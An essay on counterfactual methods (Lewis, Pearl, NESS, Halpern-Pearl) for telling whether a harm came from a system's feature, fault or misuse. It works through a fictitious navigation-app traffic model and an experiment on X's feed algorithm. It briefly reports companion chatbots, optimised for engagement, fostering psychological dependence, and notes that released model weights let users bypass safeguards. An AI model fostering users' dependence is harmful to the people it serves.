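# Feature, malfunction or misuse: counterfactual tests for what explains a harm

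## Three explanations of a harm

A counterfactual test is a question of the form "had this one thing been different, would the harm still have happened?" Engineers, accident investigators, courts and philosophers use such questions to work out what explains a harm involving a machine or software. Usually they have to choose among three explanations. The system may have caused the harm by working as its makers built or trained it to, it may have broken down, or someone may have used it for a bad purpose.

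Suppose a navigation app sends drivers down a residential street one morning, the street jams, and an ambulance reaches its patient late. There are three possible explanations, which would all look the same to someone standing on the pavement. The app's routing rule favours shortcuts, and it may have found one that morning and sent everybody through it. The app's feed of road closures may have been stale, so that the app steered traffic around a main road that had reopened the night before. Or a commuter may have sent in false reports of congestion on the main road to keep other drivers off it.

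A one-line model keeps them apart:

T = 100 + s + m + u

T is the number of cars an hour on the street. Local traffic accounts for 100 of them, the shortcut preference adds s, the stale feed adds m and the false reports add u. The street jams when T exceeds 300. The app, the street and the numbers are fictitious. The sum is crude because it treats the three sources of added cars as independent. In a real app, false reports would divert few drivers unless the routing rule was already searching for alternative routes. But the sum is exact enough to show what each test changes and what it leaves unchanged.

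### Feature, malfunction, misuse

A feature is a property that a system has and exercises when it works as its makers built or trained it to. It is a "positive" property only in the sense that it is present and operating, so the shortcut preference is a feature whether or not the residents like it.

A system malfunctions when it departs from the way it is supposed to work, judged by a stated standard. The standard has to be set first, because people who disagree about what an app is supposed to do will disagree about when it has malfunctioned.

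A person misuses a system when they use it for a harmful purpose or in a way its provider did not intend. Some definitions are narrower. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety plan from the AI company Google DeepMind, for example, counts a case as misuse only if the user intentionally uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. The commuter who makes false reports wants an empty road and does not intend to harm any patient, so he is misusing the app under the wide definition but not under the narrow one.

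Published lists of AI risks divide these categories differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and count loss of human control over AI as a malfunction. The DeepMind plan separates misalignment, where harm comes from reasons inside the system or its training that the designers would not endorse, from mistakes, where the system lacked an ability or information. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cuts across both lists by dividing dangers by whether they come from competence or incompetence. The DeepMind plan also warns that its areas overlap and leave things out. Feature, malfunction and misuse have the same limits, and all three can contribute to a single jam.

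Each test compares what happened with an alternative, called the baseline. The obvious baselines for the feed and the false reports are a current feed (m = 0) and no false reports (u = 0). The baseline for the shortcut preference is harder to choose. It could be no such preference (s = 0) or a milder one (an intermediate value of s), and the answer may change with the choice. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer makes the baseline part of causation itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the full form of a causal claim on his view as "c rather than c* caused e rather than e*". For example, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Her stealing the cake rather than leaving the shop empty-handed caused her illness, but her stealing it rather than paying for it did not.

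### Nearest worlds and interventions

"If the feed had been current, the street would not have jammed" is a counterfactual conditional, so nobody can check it by direct observation. In the best-known account of such sentences, from 1973, the philosopher David Lewis ranks all the ways things could have been, which philosophers call possible worlds, by how closely they resemble the actual world. The sentence is true if some world with a current feed and no jam is closer to the actual world than any world with a current feed and a jam. On Lewis's ranking, the nearest world with a current feed typically shares our world's past until just before the feed went stale. A small breach of natural law, which Lewis calls a "miracle", then keeps the feed current, and everything afterward follows the ordinary laws.

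The jam delayed the ambulance and also led residents to phone the council to complain. If the residents had kept quiet, the jam would still have happened, because it came earlier and we hold the past fixed. We therefore can't conclude that the ambulance would have been on time if nobody had complained. That conclusion requires inferring that without the complaints there would have been no jam, which Lewis calls backtracking and disallows.

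The computer scientist Judea Pearl gets to counterfactuals by way of equations. A structural causal model is a set of variables together with equations stating how each variable depends on others, and the traffic sum is a very small one. To find out what would have happened had X been x, Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, replaces the equation for X with the constant x, leaves every other equation as it was and solves for the outcome. The replacement is an intervention, written do(X = x). More formally, let M be the model, b the background conditions and M_x the model after the replacement. Then Y_x(b), the value Y would have had if X had been x, is by definition the solution for Y in M_x under the same b. (Pearl's own letter for the background conditions is u, which in the traffic model stands for something else.)

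Pearl's procedure has three steps. Suppose a roadside counter recorded 350 cars an hour, and the company's logs show s = 30 and m = 220. The first step, abduction, infers the unrecorded value from the evidence. Here u = 350 − 100 − 30 − 220 = 0, so the commuter contributed nothing to the traffic. The second step, action, replaces the equation that set m with m = 0. The third, prediction, solves the altered model, which gives T = 130. The stale feed is therefore a but-for cause of the jam, a factor without which the harm would not have occurred.

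Lewis and Pearl agree about a case like this one, and Pearl's surgery on the equation plays much the same role as Lewis's small miracle. They disagree about what makes the answer right. "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started" strikes most people as true. Yet the philosopher Kit Fine pointed out that a world in which he pressed the button but someone had disconnected the switch, so that nothing followed, is much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis answered by refining what counts as resemblance. Pearl thinks the appeal to resemblance is unnecessary, because an intervention sets the button to "pressed" and leaves the wiring unchanged.

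Lewis's account assigns a truth value to every counterfactual sentence, whereas Pearl's original version excludes suppositions such as "had X been x1 or x2", as Pearl (2017) acknowledges in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*. That restriction is rather useful for explaining harms, because somebody has to choose the baseline by picking a number before "had the shortcut preference been weaker or absent" can go into the traffic equation.

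The company could switch the shortcut preference on and off at random over a hundred mornings and measure the average effect on the street. That would show what the preference tends to do, but the patient's family wants to know the actual cause of this jam on this morning, and nobody can run the morning twice. Pearl similarly points out that no medical trial can directly measure what fraction of the patients who recovered under treatment would have failed to recover without it, since doctors cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. Answers about a single case therefore depend on the model and are only as good as its equations.

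### Why the explanation matters

The remedy for a fault is to repair it. The DeepMind plan gives the example of an AI system that failed to recognise sarcasm and passed on, as serious advice, the suggestion that glue helps cheese stick to pizza. Nobody wanted that output, and the plan's main remedy for such mistakes is to make systems more capable. The stale feed is a more ordinary example of a fault, and the error goes away once the app has correct information about the main road.

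When a harm comes from a feature, the product has no fault to repair. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which AI products that developers had optimised for user engagement, including some companion chatbots, fostered psychological dependence. Optimising these products more skilfully for engagement would, if anything, deepen the dependence. The developers have to change the target, which is harder than a repair because they must choose between what users want in the moment and what the same users say they want on reflection.

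When misuse explains a harm, the product may need no change, at least for most of its users. For example, in one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. Clones this realistic are useful to film studios as well as fraudsters. The remedies Bengio and colleagues list include limiting access to vetted users and adding filters that stop a model from producing harmful content. Both fail once a developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a malicious user can then bypass the safeguards.

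A wrong explanation of a harm can lead people to fix the wrong thing. After a self-driving Uber car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed brittle computer vision. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) report that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had deliberately switched the brake off because they feared an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. On that account, better vision would not have prevented the death. Zwetsloot and Dafoe trace the engineers' decision to their wish to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. They argue that when people talk about accidents and misuse, they implicitly rely on "policy counterfactuals" in which changing a single careless engineer or malicious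 user lowers the risk. In many situations, they think, changing any one agent would leave the risk about the same. If that is right, preventing some harms will require a larger change than any one-variable test describes.

A remedy for one problem can also make another more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI systems with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, although they hold that some approaches could in principle avoid this. The navigation company could face a smaller version of this problem. If it fixes the stale feed by letting drivers report closures and reopenings live, the commuter could lie about those too.

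### Explanation, blame and liability

Explaining a harm is different from blaming someone for it. Suppose s = 220 and the other two terms are zero, so that T = 320 and the street jams. Without the 100 local cars, T would be 220 and the street would not jam. The residents' own driving is therefore a but-for cause of the jam, but it would be absurd to blame them for it. Someone can also deserve blame for conduct that does not explain the harm. If s = 250 and u = 10, the street jams at 360 cars an hour. The commuter behaved badly by making false reports, but the street would have jammed without them, at 350 cars an hour.

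Philosophers illustrate the first of these problems with a story in which a gardener fails to water someone's flowers while the owner is on holiday, and the flowers die. The Queen also failed to water them, and they would have lived if either had done so, yet many people count only the gardener's failure as a cause. One response, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to require that a cause also be deviant or abnormal. The gardener's failure meets this condition because the gardener was supposed to water the flowers. Lewis preferred to say that both omissions are causes, but that mentioning the Queen's is pointless when the question is who is at fault. His view has the advantage of letting an investigator settle what made a difference before arguing about who was supposed to do what, whereas requiring causes to be deviant makes part of that argument necessary to identify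 the cause.

An intervention, in the technical sense, need not involve human action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* stresses. Setting m to zero does not assume that anyone could have refreshed the feed at seven that morning. If no one could have, the engineer on duty has a good excuse, but the feed still explains the jam.

Ordinary words for harms blur this distinction. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong forum post about existential risk from AI, one reader took "accident" to imply that nobody had been negligent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, took it to imply nearly the opposite, noting that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Two investigators could therefore agree on every counterfactual about a crash and still disagree about whether to call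 it an accident.

Legal liability is a further question, though it also involves a counterfactual test. Hitchcock (2021) notes in *Pearl on Actual Causation* that Pearl's definitions of actual cause build on the common law's but-for test. A court that finds the stale feed was a but-for cause of the ambulance's delay must still decide whether the company owed the patient anything. Two legal systems could reach different decisions about compensation even if they agreed that the feed was a cause.

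## Repairing the fault, removing the feature, replacing the user

Each of the three explanations of a harm has its own counterfactual test. In the repair test, investigators ask whether the harm would have occurred without the fault if everything else had been the same. In the removal test, they ask whether it would have occurred with the feature set to a stated baseline and everything else unchanged. In the user test, they ask whether it would have occurred if everyone had used the system in the ordinary way. These names, and the rule that combines the tests, are a simplified summary of questions that courts, engineers and statisticians ask in various forms. No single author presents them as a doctrine.

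### What each test changes

The repair test for the navigation app sets m to zero and keeps s and u at the values they had that morning. If the street clears, the stale feed was a but-for cause of the jam. If the street stays jammed, a current feed would not have helped the patient, although the company should presumably still fix the feed.

A repair should change as little as possible. In a negligence case, according to Robertson (2009) in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the court identifies the injury and the careless conduct, imagines the conduct corrected just enough to make it non-negligent, "changing nothing else", and asks whether the victim would probably have escaped the injury. If a speeding driver hits a pedestrian, the court compares the collision with the same journey at a safe speed. The pedestrian would also have been unhurt had the driver stayed at home, but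 that doesn't show whether the speeding caused the injury. Likewise, the faulty app should be compared with one that has a current feed, because an app with no feed is a different product. Courts do not always apply this restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* reports that they only "occasionally and inconsistently" excuse a defendant when the harm depended on the act but not on the aspect of it that made the defendant culpable.

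In *The Probability of Causation*, Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) hold fixed only what happened before the change or at the same moment, and let later events differ, much as Lewis does. So investigators who imagine that the feed had been current keep the commuter's false reports but let drivers take different routes. If they also held the routes fixed, they would always find that the feed made no difference, because the jam consists of cars following those routes.

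The repair test also leaves the user unchanged, even a foolish one. Robertson gives the example of a man who hurts himself by using a product dangerously and sues the manufacturer for failing to warn him. The fault is the missing warning. If the man admits that he would not have read a warning, the judge will probably rule against him, because he would have suffered the same injury with a properly labelled product.

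In the removal test, we set s to its baseline, zero in what follows, and leave the feed and the commuter as they were, even if the feed was stale or the commuter was lying. If the street clears, the feature was necessary for the jam, given any faults and misuse also present that morning.

The user test sets u to zero, which replaces the commuter with an ordinary driver who sends no false reports and leaves the app as it was. If the street still jams, the app would have delayed the ambulance even with everybody behaving well. If the street clears, the jam depended on the misuse, but it may also have depended on the app's routing rule. Lawyers have a separate rule for this situation, under which a later person's voluntary and highly culpable act can relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability even though the harm would not have happened without the earlier wrong (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

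### Three jams of 350 cars

The street can take 300 cars an hour. On each of three mornings, 350 cars an hour use it and it jams. Local traffic accounts for 100 of them, as before. In case A, the shortcut preference adds the other 250, the feed is current and no one files false reports (s = 250, m = 0, u = 0). In case B, the preference adds 100 and the stale feed adds 150 (s = 100, m = 150, u = 0). In case C, the preference adds 100 and false reports add 150 (s = 100, m = 0, u = 150).

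| Case | Actual traffic | Repair test (m = 0) | Removal test (s = 0) | User test (u = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350, jam | 350, jam | 100, clear | 350, jam |
| B | 350, jam | 200, clear | 250, clear | 350, jam |
| C | 350, jam | 350, jam | 250, clear | 200, clear |

Removing the shortcut preference clears the street in all three cases, so someone who ran only the removal test would blame the preference each time. It is indeed a but-for cause in all three. But in case B, the preference and the local traffic together put only 200 cars an hour on the street, well within its capacity, and the jam also required a stale feed. If the company acted on the removal test alone, it would scrap a feature that did no harm by itself, when it could have refreshed the feed.

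The removal test is easy to pass. Deleting the app's map of the town would also clear the street on all three mornings, since an app without a map can't give directions, but nobody would say the map explains the jam.

In case B, the feature and the fault are both necessary for the harm, and neither is enough alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts commonly hold each wrongdoer fully liable when several acts were individually necessary and only jointly sufficient for a harm. Dawid and colleagues think it is a mistake to speak of *the* cause as if the candidates excluded one another. Their example is Ted, who smoked for 20 years, lived beside a busy and polluted road, and developed lung cancer. "His smoking caused his cancer" and "the pollution caused his cancer" can both be true, so their probabilities may add up to more than one.

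### The combined condition

To find out whether the feature could have done the harm by itself, we have to take away the fault and the misuse first and only then vary the feature. The feature explains the harm without help if:

1. the harm occurs with the feature present, no fault and normal use; and
2. the harm does not occur with the feature at baseline, no fault and normal use.

T(s, m, u) is the traffic that the model gives for those three values. The condition is T(s, 0, 0) > 300 and T(0, 0, 0) ≤ 300. The second part holds in all three cases, because T(0, 0, 0) is the 100 local cars. The first part holds only in case A, where T(250, 0, 0) = 350. In cases B and C, T(100, 0, 0) = 200 and the street is clear. So the shortcut preference explains the jam by itself in case A but only together with other factors in B and C, as most people would say before doing any arithmetic.

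We need the second part because some harms would happen anyway. If local traffic alone came to 320 cars an hour, the street would jam with or without the app. A preference for shortcuts could make the jam worse, but it would not explain why the street jammed.

The condition also works when a fault is present but makes no difference to whether the harm occurs. Suppose s = 250 and m = 150, so that T = 500. Repairing the stale feed would still leave 350 cars an hour and a jam, so the condition correctly picks out the feature. If the feed added 250 cars instead of 150, either source would be enough without the other. Neither repairing the feed nor removing the feature would then clear the street, and such overdetermined cases need further tools.

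Failing the combined condition means that the feature contributed to the harm together with another factor, which the repair and user tests identify: the stale feed in case B and the commuter in case C. But the arithmetic doesn't determine which of the two to name in the headline. The stale feed in case B would fail the same two-part condition, since 150 diverted cars plus 100 local ones don't jam the street, so the counterfactuals don't distinguish the fault from the feature. People call case B a malfunction because the feed was out of date while the shortcut preference was working as designed, and no counterfactual test supplies the standard behind that judgement.

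### Evidence for what did not happen

In an invented example, we can calculate from the equation what would have happened with a current feed. Investigators of real systems have to find a substitute for the missing observation.

Software makes it unusually practical to run the same case again. If the company kept the morning's inputs, it could feed them to the same version of the app with one setting changed and see which routes came out. Experimenters do much the same with language models when they repeat a prompt with one instruction removed. A rerun covers only the software, though, and some of the drivers who followed the original routes might have ignored the new ones.

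Investigators can use simulated people instead. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models what would happen if a platform stopped ranking posts and showed them in order of time. In the simulation, users' engagement fell on average and spread more evenly across the prominent accounts they followed. The modellers assumed that, under the chronological feed, users could see only prominent accounts they already retweeted, so the whole effect had to come from users redistributing their attention among those accounts. That assumption may be a fair approximation, but nobody observed what users would see under the chronological feed.

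An easier method is to compare a system before and after an update. One study examined how users' feeds on Twitter, now called X, changed when the company introduced a ranking algorithm in 2016. But other things change over the same period. If the navigation company added the shortcut preference in June and the street is busier in September, some of the extra traffic may be due to schools reopening after the summer.

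Randomly switching the feature on for some people and off for others deals with that problem, because the news and the school calendar affect both groups alike. The main obstacle is access, since the platforms are private. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) lists workarounds that researchers have tried, including surveys, simulations, partnerships with the companies, and software that alters a feed on the user's own device, all of which have drawbacks. The paper proposes using open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can change the recommendation system itself while real people use it.

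### A removal test on X's feed algorithm

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, used this choice to run a field experiment without the company's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, recorded which feed each person already used, and paid everyone to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

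About 76% of the participants had started on the algorithmic feed and 24% on the chronological one, so the study contains two experiments. One measures the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who started on the chronological feed. The other, which is the actual removal test, measures the effect of switching it off for the rest.

Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The share with negative views of Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, was 40.9%, compared with 33.4%. An index of all the questions about policy and current events showed a small but statistically significant shift of 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect. The differences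 on the same two questions were one percentage point or less and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch changed people's party loyalties or the hostility between the two sides.

A researcher who had run only the switching-off half would have reported that the algorithm had no political effect. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election reported this result after replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one. Their explanation for the asymmetry is that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and people keep following them after it is switched off. They estimated that participants they had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than participants who had never switched.

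Suppose that in case A, after a year of using the app, 210 of the 250 drivers take the shortcut from habit. Switching the preference off today would remove only 40 cars an hour. The street would still jam, at 310 cars an hour, and the preference would seem not to be the cause. But if the app had never had the preference, there would have been only 100 cars an hour. In any removal test, the baseline therefore has to apply from before the feature began to have its effect, which is usually much earlier than the morning of the accident.

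The follow lists may not fully explain the asymmetry. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have a college education. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they concede that the groups may also have differed in ways they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. They also relied on most participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed. About 85% said they had done so most or all of the time.

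The researchers came much closer to observing the counterfactual itself when they studied the content of the feeds. Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in a person's algorithmic feed than in their chronological feed, and posts from political activists were 27% more common. This comparison is in effect a rerun, which is possible for feeds but not for opinions because software can produce two feeds for one person.

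Whether a shift in political opinion is a harm is a separate question, and the design would be the same for an outcome everyone deplored. But even then the experiment would not meet the combined condition. Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm and left in place whatever bugs and organised manipulation X had that summer. If fake accounts were manipulating the ranking, their influence on the algorithmic feed would count as part of the algorithm's effect, just as the commuter's lies in case C make the shortcut preference appear responsible. To show that the algorithm had the effect on its own, someone would have to find a similar shift with correct code and honest users, which is hard to arrange from outside the company.

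The study also varied the feed one person at a time. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that such experiments miss an important effect. Ranking gives some messages more reach, people who post learn which ones, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. A participant on the chronological feed still reads posts by people who write with the algorithm in mind. This is like switching off the shortcut preference on one driver's phone in case A, counting 349 cars, and concluding that the preference made no difference to the jam. Clementson's article is a commentary and doesn't measure the effect, but the gap in the method is real. A null result for individual users is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a platform removed the feature for everybody.

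### From the average user to one user

Suppose one participant switches to the algorithmic feed and seven weeks later calls the Trump investigations unacceptable. As with Pearl's medical trials, we can't tell from the experiment whether the feed caused her to hold that view, and a bigger sample wouldn't help.

Dawid and colleagues explain the difficulty with an invented trial of aspirin. Headaches go away for 30% of the people who take aspirin and 12% of those who don't. Ann took aspirin and her headache went away. Among 100 people just like her, 30 would recover with aspirin and 12 without it, but the trial doesn't measure how far those two groups overlap. If all 12 are among the 30, then 18 of the 30 owe their recovery to the aspirin, and the probability that Ann does is 60%. If none of them are, because aspirin somehow prevents their recovery, then all 30 owe their recovery to it and the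 probability is 100%. The trial's results are consistent with any probability from 60% to 100%.

The general formula gives limits for PC, the probability of causation, which is the probability that someone who was exposed and had the outcome would not have had it without the exposure. Let p₁ be the proportion with the outcome among people exposed and p₀ the proportion among people not exposed. Then:

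max(0, 1 − p₀/p₁) ≤ PC ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

If we treat the figures from X, p₁ = 0.252 and p₀ = 0.196, as exact, the probability that the feed caused this participant's view is between 22% and 100%. Even that very wide range understates the uncertainty, because it also assumes that she resembles the others in the experiment in the relevant ways.

*Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) cites litigation over silicone breast implants in which a federal court in California required evidence that the implants at least doubled the risk before a plaintiff could prove that hers had caused her illness. Under the same assumptions, if an exposure more than doubles the risk, the lower limit on the probability of causation is above 50%, which is what a plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show. But Dawid and colleagues point out that the probability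 can also be above 50% when the increase in risk is smaller. The algorithm raised the proportion calling the investigations unacceptable by a factor of only about 1.3, yet the probability that it caused this participant's view could still be well above half. A plaintiff who can't show a doubled risk has therefore failed to prove her case, but the exposure may still have caused her illness.

Further assumptions can narrow the range. A common one is that the exposure never prevents the outcome, which makes the answer exactly 60% for Ann and 22% for the X user. This assumption seems reasonable for aspirin but more doubtful for a feed, since showing people more political posts of several kinds may well lead a few of them to drop a view they would otherwise have held.

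More data can also help, sometimes a lot. Dawid and colleagues describe a method by Jin Tian and Judea Pearl that combines a randomised trial with observations of people who chose for themselves. The trial shows that 12% of people would recover without aspirin. Suppose that in a similar population, where people choose whether to take aspirin, 12% of everyone both skip it and recover. They account for everyone who would recover without it. So nobody who chose to take aspirin would have recovered without it, and if Ann is like them, the aspirin certainly cured her.

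Data will rarely be this neat. Another approach is to look at the steps between cause and effect, such as whether the participant began following activist accounts before her opinion changed. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) derives the limits for chains of such yes-or-no steps and finds that even in ideal conditions the extra evidence may narrow the range only modestly. The navigation company is in a better position because it has the routing rule and the morning's logs. It can compute the route the app would have given each driver with a current feed, and has to estimate only how many would have followed it. X could similarly reconstruct the posts a user would have seen, but its logs can't show what she would have believed after reading them.

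## Backup causes, joint causes and the choice of baseline

On a fourth morning, case D, the shortcut preference and the stale feed each send 250 extra cars an hour down the residential street, and nobody files false reports (s = 250, m = 250, u = 0). Traffic reaches 600 cars an hour, twice what the street can take. Correcting only one of the two would leave 350 cars and a jam, so neither the feature nor the fault is a but-for cause. An investigator who ran only the repair test and the removal test would conclude that nothing about the app caused the jam, even though the street would have carried only its 100 local cars if both were corrected.

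The combined condition doesn't distinguish the feature from the fault either. It picks out the feature, since T(250, 0, 0) = 350 and T(0, 0, 0) = 100. The same condition written for the fault picks out the fault, since T(0, 250, 0) is also 350.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers call a case like D overdetermination. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), writers commonly use the word when two or more distinct sets of causes are each sufficient for the outcome.

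In preemption, by contrast, one cause acts before a backup can. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) takes the standard example from the philosophical literature. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy hadn't thrown. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though everyone wants to say that she broke the bottle and Billy didn't.

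The app could produce such a case. Suppose it applies the shortcut rule first, then checks the road-closure feed only for drivers the rule has left on the main road. One morning the rule diverts 250 drivers. The feed is stale, but no drivers remain for it to misdirect. Without the shortcut rule, the app would have checked the feed for the same 250 drivers, and the stale feed would have sent them down the same street, so traffic is 350 cars an hour either way.

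The stale feed put 250 cars on the street in case D but none in the preemption case, where it would have done so if the other factor had been absent. The but-for test gives the same result in both cases, that neither factor made a difference. The company's logs can show the difference between the cases if they record which rule routed each car.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", is a legal test for overdetermined harms. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described it, and Richard Wright developed it in detail. On Halpern's reading in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), A is a cause of B if some set of events that actually occurred includes A and is sufficient for B, but would not be sufficient without A.

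In case D, one possible set consists of the 100 local cars and the 250 cars diverted by the shortcut preference. These 350 cars are enough for a jam, but the 100 local cars alone are not, so the preference is a cause. The stale feed is also a cause, because we can build the set with the feed instead of the preference. We may leave either factor out of the set even though it was present that morning. By the same reasoning, the residents' own driving is a cause because it raises the total from 250 cars to 350, although the app's 500 cars would have jammed the street without the residents.

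The test's weak point is the word "sufficient". Halpern illustrates this with an example that Wright also considered. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking still seem sufficient for Pamela's death, so the test counts Claire's act as a cause. Wright answers that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern agrees that this matters but doesn't see how the test includes that condition, because the poisoning and the drinking guarantee her death whether or not she lives long enough for the poison to act.

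The preempted feed raises the same problem. A stale feed, together with the local traffic and 250 drivers who need directions, guarantees a jam whichever rule routes the drivers. So on a loose reading of "sufficient", the feed counts as a cause of a jam to which it added no cars. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) avoids this by defining sufficiency through the structural equation for the effect. In T = 100 + s + m, the feed's contribution m was zero, so the feed does not count as a cause under that definition.

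### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but allowed investigators to hold other variables fixed while they run it. Their definition of actual cause has three versions, from 2001, 2005 and 2015, and these disagree about case D. What follows uses the 2015 version, which Halpern calls the modified definition, except where it says otherwise. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

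1. X = x and the outcome both actually happened;
2. there is another value x′, and a (possibly empty) set of other variables W, such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values; and
3. no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

X may consist of several variables, each of which is then "part of a cause". If W is empty, the second condition is the ordinary but-for test.

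In the preemption case, we hold m at its actual value of zero and set s to zero. That leaves 100 cars, so the shortcut preference is an actual cause. If the feed had been current, the street would still have had 350 cars on it, whatever else we held at its actual value, so the stale feed is not a cause. Halpern gets the right answer for Suzy and Billy in the same way, by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The imagined traffic situation is odd, since 250 drivers reach a stale feed that misdirects none of them. Halpern's justification is that when we argue that Suzy's throw was the cause, we do point to what actually happened to each rock.

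In case D, setting s to zero and holding m at 250 leaves 350 cars, so the preference is not a cause by itself, and neither is the feed. Setting both to zero clears the street. The actual cause is therefore the pair, and the feature and the fault are each part of it. (This treats the 100 local cars as fixed background. If we let them vary too, the local traffic together with either of the other two is also a cause.)

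The 2001 and 2005 versions let us set other variables to values they did not actually have. We can then suppose that the feed was current, find that the outcome now depends on the preference, and call the preference a cause on its own. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start the forest fire. The lightning and the match are each a cause under the older versions, but each is only part of a cause under the modified one.

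This is partly a disagreement about words. Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause is often what his definition calls part of a cause, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) reports that on this reading, the 2005 and 2015 versions disagree on only three of his examples. But the newer wording is more useful to somebody who has to fix the app, because it distinguishes case B from case D, and the older versions give the same verdict on both. In case B, where the street jams only because the preference and the feed act together, each is a cause by itself, and correcting either one would have prevented the jam. In case D, the cause is the pair, and the company has to correct both.

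Halpern and Pearl also had reasons to restrict which changes to the facts investigators may imagine. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Under the 2001 version of their definition, A's loading the gun was a cause of the death, because we could suppose that B had fired and C had not. The 2005 version added a condition to exclude this result. The modified definition doesn't need the condition because it doesn't let us change the fact that B didn't fire.

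With many contributors, though, the modified definition produces long lists of causes. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, each of the 462 possible groups of six voters is a cause. *What caused what?* (2017) objects that each voter is then part of 252 causes.

More seriously, the verdict depends on which variables the model contains. Halpern shows that if we add variables recording how the forest fire started (lightning alone, match alone or both), the lightning and the match each become a full cause under the modified definition. If we add only a variable for "match without lightning", the lightning becomes the sole cause. An analyst could do the same to case D and attribute the whole jam to the shortcut preference, and a colleague could add the mirror-image variable and attribute it all to the feed. Halpern thinks the verdict should depend on the model, because people can then argue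 about which model better describes the world. That seems right when the models make different predictions, but these two predict the same traffic under every combination of feed and preference. Traffic counts therefore couldn't show which model is better, and the analysts would have to defend their variables by explaining what they want to know.

### Degrees of responsibility

The 2001 version treats the feature as a cause in both B and D, but it seems to matter less in D, where the fault would have been enough without it. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this thought into a number. Let k be the smallest number of other variables we would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor in question. The factor's degree of responsibility is then

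1/(k + 1)

and it is zero if the factor is not a cause at all. When a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is already critical, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. When the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is critical, and the degree is 1/6.

In case B, the jam already depends on both the feed and the preference, so each has degree 1. In case D, the preference makes a difference only after the feed is corrected, and vice versa, so k = 1 and each has degree 1/2. These degrees aren't shares of a total, since the two in case B add up to 2. The residents' driving also has degree 1 in that case, because without the local cars there would have been only 250 cars.

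The measure also ignores the size of a contribution. Suppose the shortcut preference adds 250 cars and the commuter's false reports add 10, making 360. The street would have jammed without the commuter. But if we weaken the preference to s = 195, traffic is 305 with his reports and 295 without them. That one change makes him critical, so he gets a degree of 1/2 for adding ten cars. If the model only allows the preference to be on or off, we can't make that change and his degree is zero. Halpern has a similar example in which a voter who controls one vote gets degree 1/2 alongside an ally who controls 1,000, provided the ally is allowed to split them. He calls the definition naive and considers alternatives, such as weighting the variables or using 1/2ᵏ. Using 1/2ᵏ would change nothing in B or D, because the two formulas agree when k is 0 or 1.

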